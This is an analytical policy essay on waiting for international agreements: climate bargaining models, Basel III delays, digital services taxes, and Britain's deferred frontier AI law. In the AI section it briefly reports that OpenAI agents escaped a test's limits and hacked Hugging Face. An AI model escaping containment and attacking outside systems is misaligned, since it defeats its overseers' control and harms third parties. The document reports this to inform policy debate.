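Pending talks also affect what governments do in the meantime. A government considering an early cut may worry that it will have less to offer in the negotiations. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, examined this worry in a mathematical model, first without talks and then with them.

*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann, 2004) gives a numerical example of the case without talks. Five countries decide at the same time how much pollution to cut. Each extra cut costs a country more than the last, and benefits it less the more the world has already cut. If all five consider only their own interests, country 1 cuts 30 units and the others cut 47 each, for a total of 218.

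Country 1 now decides to cut 40 units, perhaps because its voters care about people elsewhere. An extra cut is then worth slightly less to the other four countries, so each reduces its own cut to 46 units. This cancels 4 of Country 1's 10 extra units, but the total still rises from 218 to 224, so acting alone helps.

The result can reverse if negotiations follow. In Hoel's model, countries bargain over how much to cut, but a simpler example shows why the leader's position gets worse. Suppose country A can cut 2 units of pollution a year at a cost of 3, and country B can cut 4 units at a cost of 5. Each unit cut is worth 1 to each country, whoever cuts it. Neither country gains by acting alone, but if both agree to act, each receives a benefit of 6, leaving A better off by 3 and B by 1.

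If A has already made its cut, B benefits from those 2 units whatever it does. B would have to pay 5 for a further benefit of 4, so it refuses. The world then cuts 2 units a year instead of the 6 the deal would have brought.

This makes a real case for waiting, but the case depends on how long the talks last and how likely they are to succeed. Suppose that A would make its cut anyway if the talks failed. Over 30 years, acting at once cuts 60 units. If A waits w years for talks that have a chance p of succeeding, the expected cut is:

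(30 − w) × (2 + 4p)

If the wait is one year, this is more than 60 when the talks have more than about a 2 per cent chance of success. If the wait is 15 years, which is how long the aviation exemption has lasted, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. A minister who cites the bargaining argument should therefore be able to give a date for the end of the talks.

The argument also assumes that A has nothing else to offer and cannot reverse its cut. The EU's aviation law was different because it charged foreign airlines, and the EU could offer to suspend it in return for a global scheme. A country can also pay others to join, or threaten to restrict trade with those that do not.

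Acting first can also give others useful information. In Brandt (2003), a country privately learns that cutting pollution is cheap. If costs elsewhere are likely to be similar, its early cut reveals the low cost and can prompt others to act. In a later model by Brandt (2013), a credible early cut is a sign that the damage from emissions is high, so others cut more and total emissions fall. Copeland and Taylor show that, with international trade, cuts by rich countries can also lead poor countries to cut emissions in their own interest, which does not happen in their model without trade.

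The American ban on CFC spray cans offers evidence both for and against waiting for international agreement. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter warned that the ban had cut the country's share of world emissions from about 50 to roughly 20 per cent, and might have seriously eroded its bargaining leverage. But the ban also made the later Montreal Protocol cheaper for American producers, and nobody can know whether a treaty would have come sooner without it.

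Sturm and Weimann also tested in the laboratory whether a good example persuades others. They had 120 economics students play the five-country game in groups, ten times each. In half of the groups, the student playing country 1 chose first and the others saw the choice. In the early rounds, most of these leaders made cuts close to the level best for the whole group, but few of the others followed, and most took advantage of them. This supports Hoel's assumption that others will not simply copy a leader. However, a lesson beforehand had shown the students how free riding pays, which may have made them less cooperative.

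### Holding back before the talks

If countries get no credit in the negotiations for emissions cuts they made before the talks, each has a reason to delay cutting. Beccherle and Tirole (2011) study this in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, using a model with two regions and two periods. In the first period, each region chooses a policy that affects how much it will cost to cut emissions later. In the second, the regions negotiate.

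Power plants can illustrate the model. Each of the two regions has 100 dirty plants and can clean some in each of two periods. In either period, the first plant a region cleans costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on. Every plant still dirty after the second period does 20 units of damage to each region, or 40 in all.

| | Cleaned in period 1 | Cleaned in period 2 | Still dirty in each region |
|---|---|---|---|
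| Binding agreement from the start | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Agreement only in period 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| No agreement | 20 | 20 | 60 |

With an agreement from the start, both regions clean plants until cleaning the next one would cost more than the 40 units of damage it does. If the talks come later, each region stops in the first period at a cost of 20, the damage a plant does to that region alone. Cleaning another plant would also save the other region 20, but that region would get the benefit even if the talks failed, so it has no reason to pay for the cleaning. The late agreement leaves twice as many dirty plants as an early one, even though both regions carry it out in full.

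Beccherle and Tirole distinguish three motives for holding back. A region that stays dirty makes a breakdown in the talks more painful for the other side, which may then accept worse terms. A region also invests less early on because the talks may fail, in which case it would cut emissions less. If each extra tonne does more damage than the last, a region that commits itself to polluting pushes others to cut more.

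In the power plant example, a late agreement is still better than none. Beccherle and Tirole show that under other assumptions it can be worse, leaving emissions higher than if the regions had never expected to negotiate. For example, a government that expects talks may give companies pollution permits for future years, which makes a later cut more expensive and strengthens the government's claim to a generous limit. Beccherle and Tirole suggest that if countries cannot agree on an ambitious treaty, they should at least agree to restrict such permits.

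These motives disappear if the agreement is binding from the start, or if nobody expects an agreement at all. The result can also depend on who invests. In a model by Muûls (2008), companies invest in research that makes later cuts cheaper, which improves their government's bargaining position. A government that says it must hold back to protect its bargaining position should therefore explain why cheaper cuts would weaken that position.

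Negotiators can also reduce the incentive to hold back by measuring each country's effort from a past year, since no country can raise its past emissions. CORSIA's 2019 baseline does this, but ICAO changed the baseline in 2020, which shows that members may move the starting point when it becomes inconvenient.

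## Finding out who is waiting for whom: bank capital rules and digital taxes

A government can have a good reason to wait for another government and still wait in vain, because the other one is waiting too. An analyst can check for this by drawing an arrow from each actor to everyone it is waiting for. If Britain will act once the EU does, the EU once the United States does, and the United States once Britain does, the arrows form a circle and waiting longer will not help. If the United States is waiting for nobody, the arrows form a line, and once it acts, the EU and then Britain can follow.

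If every member of a group is waiting for another member, and we draw an arrow from each member to the one it is waiting for, the arrows always contain a circle. If you start with any member and follow the arrows, you eventually return to a member you have already passed, because the group is finite and every member has an arrow.

Whether a country is stuck also depends on how its condition is worded. A country that will act only after both its partners have acted is stuck if either partner is stuck, while a country that needs only one of them to act is stuck only if both are. An arrow also disappears when a wait reaches its end date.

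When each country is waiting for the next and the last one does not want to act, the wait can be as hopeless as when countries wait for each other in a circle. For both bank capital rules and digital taxes, the last country turned out to be the United States.

### What the bank rules require

Capital is the money that a bank raises from its shareholders and certain investors instead of borrowing it from depositors and lenders, and it absorbs the bank's losses first. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards for how much capital banks need. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee agreed on standards called Basel III and completed the last part in December 2017.

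Banks weight each asset by its risk and must hold capital of at least 8 per cent of the weighted total, plus some extra. A loan of €100 million with a weight of 50 per cent counts as €50 million, so it needs at least €4 million of capital. Large banks may work out many of the weights with their own models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), which sets out the final British rules, notes that the Basel Committee found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks did this.

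The 2017 agreement therefore limits how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement. The weighted total must be at least 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives (the "output floor"). If the formula gives €80 billion and the bank's models give €40 billion, the bank must use €58 billion, and its minimum capital rises from €3.2 billion to €4.64 billion.

The package also includes new rules for the trading book, meaning the shares, bonds and derivatives that banks hold to trade. Banks either use a standard formula, which usually requires more capital, or build internal models that must pass regular tests.

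### Nine decisions to move or soften the rules

The Basel Committee's members agreed to start applying the rules on 1 January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. Britain and the EU later chose 1 January 2025, and in July 2023 American regulators proposed starting in July 2025. The table shows what happened next and the reasons officials gave.

| Decided | By | What moved | New start date | Official ground |
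|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Britain | Whole package | 1 July 2025 | Time to finish the rules and help banks plan |
| July 2024 | EU | Trading rules | 1 January 2026 | Other major jurisdictions had no clear rules or timetable |
| September 2024 | United States | Whole package | None | Comments on the 2023 proposal |
| September 2024 | Britain | Whole package | 1 January 2026 | Consultation responses and other countries' timetables |
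| January 2025 | Britain | Whole package | 1 January 2027 | Unclear American plans; competitiveness and growth |
| June 2025 | EU | Trading rules | 1 January 2027 | Further delays abroad |
| July 2025 | Britain | Internal models for trading | 1 January 2028 | Time for international coordination |
| March 2026 | United States | Whole package, in a new proposal | Two calendar quarters after adoption | Existing rules limit lending and push business to less regulated firms |
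| June 2026 | EU | Any extra capital under the trading rules | 1 January 2030 | Delays and different rules abroad, above all in the United States |

None of Britain's postponements was longer than a year, but the six-month delay announced in September 2023 has grown to two years. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, limited the damage by shortening the phase-in period each time it moved the whole package, so that the rules would still apply in full from 1 January 2030.

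EU legislators let the European Commission postpone the trading rules by at most two years, and by June 2025 it had used all of that time. But they had also let it make amendments lasting up to three years. In June 2026 it used that power to let any bank whose capital requirement would rise apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. If a bank needed €100 million under the old method and needs €130 million under the new one, a multiplier of about 0.77 brings the requirement back to €100 million. The new rules formally start on time, in January 2027, but until the end of 2029 they need not raise any bank's capital requirement.

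### Drawing the arrows

In January 2025 Britain said that it wanted to see what the United States would do. The EU did much the same. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan had already introduced the trading rules by mid-2024, but the Commission was more concerned about the EU's main competitors, above all those in the United States. A condition such as "once three major financial centres have started" might have ended the wait much sooner.

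Britain and the EU also gave each other some reason to wait. A month after the EU's second delay, Britain proposed to delay its rules on internal models. In 2026 the Commission mentioned Britain's 2028 date when explaining why it wanted to ease the EU's trading rules. This could not keep them waiting indefinitely, because both had set dates.

American regulators did not officially wait for anyone. They dropped their 2023 proposal after what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls a "significant backlash" at home. Critics argued, among other things, that a large increase in capital would weaken American banks against foreign rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. If American regulators had given that as their reason for waiting, they and European regulators would have been waiting for each other.

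So Britain and the EU were waiting for the United States, which was deciding on domestic grounds rather than waiting for them, and that kind of wait can end. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that on 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected the central bank to adopt the rules that month. They would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, or around July 2027, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*. Britain is due to apply most of its own package six months before that, so it was waiting for the Americans to make their plans clear, not to go first.

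### The case for waiting

Trading moves across borders more easily than most banking. If a derivative requires a London bank to hold £10 million more capital than a New York bank, and shareholders expect a return of 10 per cent a year, the London bank has to earn an extra £1 million a year from the client, who can deal with the New York bank instead. A family buying a house in Leeds can't switch to a New York bank in this way.

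Banks also pay more to adapt to two rule changes than to one. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the British regulator thought starting the rules on internal models before other major jurisdictions would risk "additional operational burdens and complexity". Banks in countries that went ahead may face a second change. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that UBS of Switzerland and the Bank of Montreal, which already follow the new trading rules, believe their regulators could still copy the softer American version.

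A European regulator that had matched the American capital proposal of 2023 would now have much stricter rules than the United States. By American estimates, that proposal would have raised core capital requirements by 16 per cent for the affected banks, and the milder version outlined in 2024 would have raised them by 9 per cent for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The 2026 proposals would lower them by 4.8 per cent for the biggest banks, as National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports. These estimates cover somewhat different groups of banks, but if a bank needs $100 billion of capital today, the first plan would have required about $116 billion and the latest would require about $95 billion.

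The Federal Reserve (2026) argues that many existing requirements restricted lending and pushed business to less regulated firms outside the banking system without making banks much safer. That is a reason to question the rules but not to wait for other countries, because hedge funds and private lenders would escape the rules even if every country adopted them on the same day.

### The case against

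The argument about trading applies to only part of the package. The EU recognised this and applied almost everything else in January 2025, while Britain held back the whole package, including its rules for mortgages and business loans. In July 2025 Britain proposed to delay only the rules for internal models, which are used mainly by large international trading firms. It could have proposed this in January, and the other rules might then have started a year earlier.

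The British regulator's estimate also weakens the competitiveness argument. In September 2024 it expected the package to raise major British banks' main capital requirements by less than 1 per cent on average once it applied in full. On that estimate, going ahead would have put most banks at little disadvantage. The delay probably did little harm either, although banks that trade a lot could face much bigger changes than the average.

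Delay also created new reasons to weaken the rules. Banks need price data to use internal models, and they must hold extra capital for risks where they have too little data. The Commission's 2026 regulation explains that few banks anywhere had adopted the models and that major jurisdictions were running late, so outside suppliers had developed few data services. Banks therefore faced higher requirements than expected, and the Commission cited this as grounds for relief. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP9/26* (2026) reports that a "surprisingly small number of firms" had been planning to use internal models. It gives several reasons, including the design of the rules, so the delay was not the only cause.

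Those who waited are now following the United States towards weaker rules. The American proposal omits the output floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Commission planned to start work later in 2026 on permanent changes to its trading rules, to keep them level with the American ones. A year earlier, when the Commission announced the second delay, the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, had promised that the EU would not take part in a "race-to-the-bottom" (European Commission, *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential*, 2025). A regulator that waits to see another country's rules and then matches them lets that country decide how safe the regulator's own banks should be, though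 the EU can reply that its relief is temporary and that it has kept the output floor.

Some of the American delay had nothing to do with foreign banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after bonds it owned lost value, and American rules had let banks of its size leave such unrealised losses out of their capital figures. The 2023 proposal would have ended this for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The proposal stalled, and regulators put this change forward again in 2026. The new proposal also exempts most banks with less than $700 billion in assets from several of the other new rules, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

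### A minimum that countries may exceed

Basel standards are not law, so each government writes its own rules. The committee describes its standards as minimum requirements that members may exceed. Nothing in the Basel agreement stopped Britain or the EU from starting on time, whereas British ministers could once say that EU law stopped them from keeping foreign trawlers out of protected seas. Britain and the EU chose to delay, and they had to defend that choice on its merits.

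Switzerland went well beyond the minimum. In 2011 its parliament approved rules requiring its two biggest banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, to hold total capital of up to about 19 per cent of their weighted assets. The general Basel III requirement was 10.5 per cent, and the committee was adding up to 2.5 points for the world's most important banks. Switzerland also applied the last part of Basel III, including the trading rules, on 1 January 2025, a little over two weeks before Britain announced its third postponement.

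Switzerland had a good reason to act alone. UBS's balance sheet is now almost twice the size of the Swiss economy, so Swiss taxpayers would bear much of the cost if the bank failed, and much of the benefit of preventing a failure stays in the country. Switzerland was therefore in a game of harmony, in which a country does best to act whatever others do, even without counting the protection its rules gave other countries.

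Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 despite Switzerland's strict capital rules and had to merge with UBS. The Swiss regulator had allowed the parent bank to value its foreign subsidiaries generously, which made its capital look stronger than it was. In June 2025 the government proposed that UBS back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital, and estimated that the bank would need up to $26 billion more. UBS called the increase extreme, and newspapers reported that its executives had discussed moving its head office to the United States, though the bank said it wanted to stay. A country that goes further than others risks losing business, but both big banks kept their head offices in Switzerland after the 2011 rules.

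### Digital taxes and a deal that needed the United States

Under international tax rules, a country can generally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has offices, staff or other physical operations there. An internet company can therefore earn a lot from British users and pay little tax in Britain. Several governments responded with digital services taxes on the revenue that large companies earn from local users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Most of the companies that pay these taxes are American.

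The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosted talks on a common solution, known as Pillar One. It would cover companies with more than €20 billion in annual revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent. The countries where their customers live could tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. If a company makes a profit of €30 billion on revenue of €100 billion, €20 billion of the profit is above the margin, so those countries would share the right to tax €5 billion.

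In exchange, countries would give up their digital services taxes. Pillar One therefore set a ceiling on what a country could do alone, whereas the Basel rules set a floor. In October 2021 more than 130 countries also agreed to a standstill, under which they would introduce no new digital services taxes until the end of 2023, or until the treaty took effect if that came sooner. A government that had joined the standstill could honestly say that it had promised to wait for a limited time.

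In July 2023 most of the countries agreed to extend the standstill by a year, on the condition that at least 30 countries with enough of the affected companies signed the treaty by the end of 2023. That did not happen, and the standstill lapsed. Waiting longer was unlikely to help, because the treaty cannot take effect without the United States. It needs ratification by at least 30 countries that together hold 600 of 999 points, which it allots according to where the largest companies have their headquarters. The United States has 486 points, which leaves 513 for all the other countries.

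Everyone was therefore waiting, directly or indirectly, for the US Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States had some reason to ratify the treaty, because it would have ended foreign taxes that American companies disliked. The standstill weakened that reason by keeping more countries from introducing such taxes, but it also helped to avoid a tariff war while the talks still had a chance. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States, and the treaty cannot take effect without the American points.

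### Britain collected and Canada waited

Britain introduced a 2 per cent digital tax in April 2020 and promised to remove it once an international solution was in place. In October 2021 Britain, Austria, France, Italy and Spain agreed with the United States that they could keep their taxes until Pillar One took effect, when companies would get credit for part of what they had paid. In return, the United States dropped the retaliatory tariffs it had planned. The British tax raised £358 million in its first year and about £800 million in 2024–25. Britain kept the tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

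Canada announced a 3 per cent digital services tax in 2020 but delayed it during the international talks. Unlike its later deferral of an AI law, this delay had a clear end condition. PwC's *Canada's Digital Services Tax Act is now law* explains that the government said the tax could start as early as January 2024 if the treaty was not in force by the end of 2023, and that in July 2023 it refused to join the longer standstill. The tax became law in mid-2024 and covered revenue going back to 2022. According to KPMG (2025), it was to apply only until the treaty took effect, so it was an interim measure like the British one. Canada's parliamentary budget officer expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

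The first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax. Two days later the Canadian government announced, in the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025), that it would withdraw the tax in anticipation of a trade deal. In October Trump broke off the talks again, this time over an Ontario government advertisement about tariffs. Parliament repealed the tax in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026).

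Waiting probably made Canada's position worse. By the time it was ready to collect, the treaty had failed and a new American president was using tariffs freely, while Britain had an established tax and a record of payments. But Canada might have had to back down anyway, because it sells about three-quarters of its exports to the United States and its tax also applied to several past years.

A government that still holds back a digital services tax in favor of Pillar One is waiting for the United States, which has withdrawn from the negotiations. Fear of American tariffs may be a sound reason to wait, but the government should say so publicly so that voters can weigh the expected revenue against the trade at risk.

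## Judging a deferred AI law: the summits and the British bill

Britain has delayed its AI law, like its bank capital rules, partly because it is waiting for the United States. The government now wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on common safeguards before Britain legislates. Britain has sought international agreement on AI since it hosted the first AI summit in 2023, and the summits give some idea of what such talks can achieve.

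### What the summits bound anyone to do

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again, and they have done both. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has led a series of international scientific reports on AI safety. The declaration did not oblige any government to regulate.

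Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to test new models before release. Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute, according to Wired-Gov. But Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and that Clark's committee wanted the next government to name the companies that refused. Neither British law nor anything the companies had signed obliged them to hand over a particular model.

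At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and nobody could penalise the eight companies that had not published one.

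The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain, China and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration that concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

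A binding agreement on AI exists outside the summits. Britain, the United States and the EU signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024. It binds the countries that ratify it, but each can decide how to apply it to private companies, so a country that ratifies it still needs its own law if it wants to regulate frontier developers.

### How the British position changed

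In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, but no such bill has appeared.

| Date | Position on the bill | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Promised | |
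| February 2025 | Postponed, according to The Guardian | Aligning with the Trump administration |
| November 2025 | No date | Ministers do not speculate about future sessions of Parliament |
| September 2026 | All options "under consideration" | The technology is still developing |
| 30 November 2026 | To follow common international principles | A common rule should come first |
| 6 December 2026 | No legal duty to test models before release | No single country can do it, and Britain could lose access to the best models |

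The November 2025 answer came from a minister in the House of Lords, who could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The September 2026 position comes from a letter that Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to MPs.

The government kept changing its reasons for delay and still produced no bill, which is grounds for suspicion. In its defence, Andy Burnham became prime minister only in July 2026 and need not answer for reasons that earlier ministers gave. Domestic problems that an international agreement would not solve also played a part. Ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Burnham had also abolished the technology department, and in September some of its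 parts had still not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

Two parliamentary committees have asked for legislation. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its examples include fake sexualised images of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners, and systems that flag workers for discipline without good cause. Business Quarter reported that the government's reply of 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

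Two days before that reply, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety:

1. There is no definition of acceptable harm or of risk thresholds.
2. The government has no legal power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and use inside companies before release are too weak.
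5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Developers do not have to report incidents.
7. The government has no power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. Victims have inadequate ways to hold companies liable and obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee said its report dealt mainly with domestic measures for the short and medium term. It also opened a call for evidence on a global convention on AI safety in 2027. The MPs were therefore asking the government to legislate and negotiate at the same time.

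### What Burnham told MPs

On 30 November 2026 Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records the four principles he then set out. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

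Burnham wants the G20 to adopt principles like these in a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit, which Britain will host. He put these principles ahead of an AI bill but acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit, according to Business Quarter. He had also told the committee that "in this period, the decisive decisions will need to be taken". If he is right, waiting a year for principles before starting on a bill is hard to defend.

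The government has taken other steps in the meantime. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government also intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

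That bill would help to protect the targets of AI-enabled attacks, but it is not a substitute for rules on AI developers. Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A duty on hospitals to report attacks within 24 hours would not make an AI company report that its own model had escaped. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) which reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

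### Would a British law work alone?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on 6 December, telling the BBC that no single country could pass one to slow or regulate frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

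Reynolds's objection is strong when a law's purpose is to stop dangerous models from existing. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and Britain cannot stop them from training a model there. Keeping a dangerous model off the British market would not be enough to protect Britain either. Burnham said that the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November had used AI tools, and a hacker abroad could use a model banned from sale in Britain.

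But a law can have other purposes. If a British employer uses AI to discipline workers, or a police force uses it to recognise faces, both the user and the person affected are in Britain. Almost all the benefit of regulating such uses would stay in Britain, so the Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposals pass the test easily. A duty to report incidents would also work if Britain acted alone, because the government would still learn about dangers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU used the same kind of power when it charged foreign airlines that flew to its airports.

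Reynolds worries more specifically that Britain would lose access to frontier models. Companies could keep their best models off the British market or stop letting the institute test them early. Officials fear that a new regulator could end this early testing, according to The Guardian. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours, and it can give such warnings in time only if it sees new models early.

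There is some evidence that companies will hold back products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release an advanced version of its Llama model in the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models there, even though the EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of the most capable models. Burnham also told Byrne that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, thought intervention was needed (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They may have meant a global rule and still dislike a British one.

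Britain can also lose its early access without passing any law. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed its decision by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A legal duty would have given developers a reason to refuse that request. It could also have subjected them to conflicting demands from two governments, and some might have left the British market as a result.

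Suppose that ten important models come out each year and that the institute tests seven of them under voluntary agreements. A law would let it test all ten if companies comply, and none if they all withdraw. On average, the institute would test more models under the law if the chance of withdrawal is below 30 per cent. The acceptable chance is lower than that, because British users would lose the models as well. The chance of withdrawal may also depend heavily on the duty, since a requirement to report an accident gives companies much less reason to leave than a power to block a release. A minister who cites access should say which duty would drive companies away and why.

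### How much safety rules cost a competitor

Governments also fear that safety rules would hold back their companies. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer said that the United States feared falling behind China and that Britain feared impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that proposed safety rules would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. If an American company has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese rival and uses 2 per cent of it to comply with the rules, it still has 9.8 times as much left.

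The estimate is a useful answer to the claim that any safety rule would lose the race, but several objections limit it:

- **Time may cost more than money.** If a company is six months ahead and must wait one month for a test before it releases a model, it loses a sixth of its lead in the market. Its researchers can carry on working during that month, so it loses less of its technical lead.
- **The figure covers fairly light rules.** A licence for each training run or a long pause would cost far more.
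- **Computing power is only part of a lead.** A rival can copy methods or hire away staff, so a ratio of 9.8 to 1 may overstate how safe the leader is.
- **Small companies pay proportionately more.** A compliance bill of £2 million is 2 per cent of a £100 million training budget but 20 per cent of a £10 million one. Legislators can deal with this by covering only the largest developers.

The estimate also has little bearing on Britain, because the race that worries most governments is between the United States and China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Britain has many AI start-ups, but most British companies buy frontier models instead of building them. They would suffer more from losing access to a model than from a 2 per cent rise in the cost of training it.

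### What a year's wait costs

The G20 summit was about a year away when Burnham spoke. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At that pace, the horizon would double about 3.3 times in a year, making it about ten times as long.

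The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. At the same rate of growth, they would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. If Britain started on its bill only after the summit and needed another year to pass it and bring it into force, the horizon would have grown about a hundredfold by then. The trend could slow down, though, and two years is a long time to extend it.

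METR's figures measure capability, and a model that can complete a software task ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Most of the tasks involve software, so they are weak evidence about other risks, such as help with biological weapons. Some dangers may barely change for a while and then rise sharply once a model can do one crucial step. The calculation therefore cannot show how much harm the wait would do, but it suggests that a rule designed for today's models may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

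Burnham offered more direct evidence of harm when he told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But one month could be exceptional, and organisations may have become better at recognising and reporting such attacks.

Waiting for a British AI law is responsible only for the harm that the law would have prevented. The law probably would not have prevented most of these attacks, because it would have had little effect on attackers using models from elsewhere. The clearer harms of waiting are harmful uses of AI within Britain, accidents that companies do not have to report, and the release of models that nobody can recall. The business committee warned that Chinese developers increasingly publish open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves and which are hard to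 control after release. British law would do little to stop those releases, but it could cover open-weight models that developers in Britain publish.

Waiting also lets a law use what governments have learned in the meantime. A bill passed in 2024 would have dealt mainly with testing before release, and MPs now also worry about what AI systems do inside companies during development. But the government could have learned this without waiting for the G20, and Parliament can amend an early law.

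### Can the G20 finish the job?

The same five checks that applied to ICAO and the IMO give a poor forecast for the compact as a source of binding rules.

| Check | The G20 talks |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Leaders can issue a declaration but cannot make binding law. Members remain free to legislate in the meantime. |
| Decision rule | Consensus, which lets a large member block or weaken the text |
| Date | November 2027, after which another country takes over the presidency |
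| Who gains from delay | Countries whose companies lead in AI, above all the United States and China |
| Failure | Britain has not said what it will do if there is no compact |

In September Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" in a speech to the United Nations. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that hours earlier President Trump had told the same meeting he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. The G20 can go ahead without a member, as it did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when leaders adopted a declaration despite an American boycott. But an AI compact without the United States would leave out the country where most leading AI companies are based.

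It is also unclear what would count as success. The Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs that Britain would share the full details of its G20 priorities only after the December 2026 summit in Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before that summit, and those standards could give the condition more substance. For now, a vague declaration would satisfy the demand for "common principles" and need not lead to a bill. Business Quarter reported that the government had set no timetable for a bill.

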